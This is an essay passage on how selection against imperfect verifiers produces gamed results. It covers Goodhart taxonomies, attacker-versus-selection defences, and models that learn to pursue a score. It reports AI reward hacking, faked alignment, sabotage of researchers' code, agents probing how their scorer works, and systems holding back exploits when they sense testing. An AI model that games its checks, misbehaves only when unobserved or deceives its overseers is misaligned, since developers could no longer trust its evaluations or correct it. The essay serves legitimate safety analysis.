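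| Extremal | Selection reaches inputs where scores and quality are no longer related in the same way | Patches that delete whole functions |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between score and quality | A patch that makes the test script stop early and report success |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with its own goals, causes or worsens any of these effects | A company that publishes only its best-scoring version |

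Regressional effects are unavoidable, because no measure is exact. Extremal effects may occur because a rule learned from a narrow range of cases is too simple, as when a reward model learns that longer answers are always better. They may also occur because the relationship between the measure and its target changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

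The chlamydia variant fits best under extremal effects, because the test makers had chosen their target using strains that all had it. A footnote in the paper treats evolution as another form of selection pressure, in which the survivors of one generation affect what the next is likely to contain. By this classification, most of the seven cases involve no adversary. Only the leaderboards clearly do, because companies that want a high ranking are agents with their own goals.

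*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) later separated these situations more sharply. It notes that a single agent optimising a system can cause failures that surprise its designers, and that researchers have many names for these failures, including distributional shift and reward hacking.

The taxonomy identifies who caused the failure, which helps someone decide whether to change an incentive or assign blame. Adversarial use is defined by what has happened to the inputs, which matters when deciding whether an old accuracy figure still applies. Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents produce their effects through the same mechanisms as in the first three rows, so an opponent doesn't need a special kind of error. Fixing a blind spot therefore helps whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it.

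### Systems that do not search for a high score

Another objection is that searching for ways to satisfy a verifier is dangerous, but an AI system doesn't have to do it. One alignment researcher imagines a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. If the child cares about working hard, he may sometimes misjudge what that requires, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes. But if he cares only about doing what his mother would call hard work, he has a reason to find out how to fool her.

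The researcher argues that people usually plan like the child who cares about the work. They think of a few plans, judge them and pick one, without searching for the plan that would impress them most. An AI system built this way could have imperfect judgement and still be safe, because it would not be searching for plans that exploit the flaws in its judgement.

A second researcher makes a similar argument about training. If a security product stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it stops almost none. But if a training method produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. On this view, computer security is a poor model for alignment until someone has created a hostile system.

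These arguments are mostly about what a finished system tries to do, and both researchers make concessions that apply to verifiers. The researcher who described the mother and child excludes rewards given during training, which change a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. The other says the way to avoid bad behaviour is not to reward it, but admits that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model whose quirks nobody fully knows. Developers who train against a verifier with a blind spot face the same difficulty.

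The comparison with a 99% reliable training method also doesn't carry over to a 99% accurate verifier. Gradient descent stays the same, but the model's outputs change, and the verifier's accuracy depends on which outputs it receives.

Someone in the same debate replied that training is a search for a program that scores well, so developers should ask in advance whether they would want the program with the best score. MIRI's dialogue similarly advises developers never to run a search that would hurt them if it found something, and not to rely on clever defences to ensure that it finds nothing. The two sides agree here more than their wording suggests, since both would rather avoid a dangerous search than defend against one.

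Developers can apply this advice to verifiers by controlling what a system is trained to optimize. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system supervised by a helper model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper's output serves as the training signal. The risk is lower if the main system is trained toward a goal largely independent of that output, for example when the helper only inspects it for unwanted goals. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing power it can spend on finding an exploit.

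### What an attacker can do that selection cannot

Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones. But selection cannot do everything a malicious person can, and some of the differences call for different defences.

An attacker can predict how the defender will behave. Manheim and Garrabrant show this with a regulator who selects on the metric

$$M_R = G_R + X$$

where $G_R$ is what the regulator wants and $X$ is error. An agent who knows this selects beforehand on

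$$M_A = G_A \times X$$

where $G_A$ is what the agent wants. For example, suppose an employer hires people by their test scores, and $X$ is a knack for tests that has nothing to do with the job. A recruiter wants to get friends hired, and half of the possible applicants are friends. The recruiter puts forward friends who are good at tests and strangers who are bad at them. Half of the applicants on the list are still friends, so it looks fair, but the employer picks the high scorers and hires mostly friends.

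Keeping the test secret would make deliberate exploitation harder, because the recruiter has to know what the test rewards. Secrecy does much less against selection, which requires only the verdicts. GenProg had no information about what its tests left out, but it still produced patches that passed the tests and were wrong in ways the tests didn't check. To weaken selection, the verifier's owner has to release fewer verdicts or keep some checks out of the process.

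An attacker can also try to cause harm, and may need only one wrong acceptance to do it. A small audit can catch errors that selection has made common, but if only one of a million accepted reports is fraudulent, an audit of 300 has a 0.03% chance of finding it. Against this kind of attack, it makes more sense to limit the damage any single acceptance can do, for instance by requiring a second approval for large payments.

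Finally, an attacker who finds a flaw can behave well in every test and use the flaw once, when the stakes are highest. Selection favours an exploit only when the exploit appears and gains something, so the exploit normally leaves traces as it spreads. A harmful habit may survive unnoticed if nothing in training triggers it, but selection cannot plan when the habit will appear. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence about someone who might be waiting than about a selection process.

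In other respects, selection is harder to defend against. It works without any understanding of the verifier, and it can't be deterred. The prospect of a criminal trial may have stopped some people from copying the cash-machine fraud, but threats have no effect on bacteria or training runs.

Many good defences work whether or not the adversary has intent. MIRI's dialogue describes a weaker one, in which a cautious programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key somewhere else, then perhaps encrypts the key as well. With seven keys, the file is much less than seven times as safe, because a trick that reveals two of them will probably reveal the rest. Panels of verifiers have the same weakness when their members share blind spots.

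A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, called a one-way hash. The computer can scramble what a user types and compare the result with the stored hash, but it can't recover the original password. The system no longer depends on nobody reading the file, so it matters less who might try. The closest equivalent for a verifier is to remove a blind spot, as Helff and colleagues did in their rule-finding tasks.

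### When a model learns to pursue the score

The distinction between selection and an intelligent attacker does not always hold, because selection can produce systems that plan. A model rewarded for a trick may learn only that trick, or it may learn something more general, such as working out how a task is scored and then doing whatever scores well.

These possibilities can look identical during training but lead to different behaviour when the verifier changes. A model that has learned to start its answers with "Certainly" will probably keep doing so for a while after the word stops raising its score, whereas a model that pursues the score will drop the word as soon as it learns that the scoring has changed, and look for another way to raise its score.

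Varied training tasks may favour a general habit of finding out what each verifier checks over a trick that works on only one kind of task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own verifier and its own blind spot, and honest attempts pass half the time. A trick that always works on one kind of task and gains nothing on the others raises the average pass rate from 50% to 50.5%. The general habit might raise it to 70%. If each starts at one in 10,000 and competes only with honest work, then by the selection formula the trick reaches a majority after 926 rounds and the general habit after 28.

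The numbers are invented, and a model has to be fairly capable before such a habit can work. But the example extends the finding by Li and colleagues that errors grow when many problems share them. Closing the blind spots one at a time would stop each narrow trick, but the habit of looking for blind spots would still work wherever one remained.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a formula that fits this situation, although they wrote it for people and incentives. In what they call the cobra effect, a regulator adds a reward to whatever the agent already wanted:

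$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + M_R$$

The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them for the money. If reinforcement learning gives a model the verifier's score as a goal, the developers have given the model an incentive to game the score, as the authorities did for the breeders with the payment. The case then also counts as adversarial under the taxonomy. But the formula applies only if the reward becomes part of the agent's goal, and the researchers who object to the word "adversarial" are right that training doesn't guarantee this.

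Experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat a verifier can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code.

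None of this other misbehaviour had earned a reward in the programming tasks, so the model was not simply pursuing the score, and training had not directly selected these acts for passing. Rewarding one kind of cheating had apparently changed the model's behaviour more generally. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

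When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the same exploit can produce either a narrow habit or something closer to hostility, depending on what the model is told about cheating. The experiment is limited evidence of how often this happens on its own, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable.

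Agents have also shown an interest in how they are scored outside experiments designed to produce that interest. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A system that investigates its scorer may, like a human attacker, recognise when someone is testing it and hold back an exploit that an auditor would notice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists this situational awareness as a reason, separate from the training signal, why a main system might exploit its helper. An auditor who relies on errors becoming common would then need checks that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and limits on what the system can do if it passes them.
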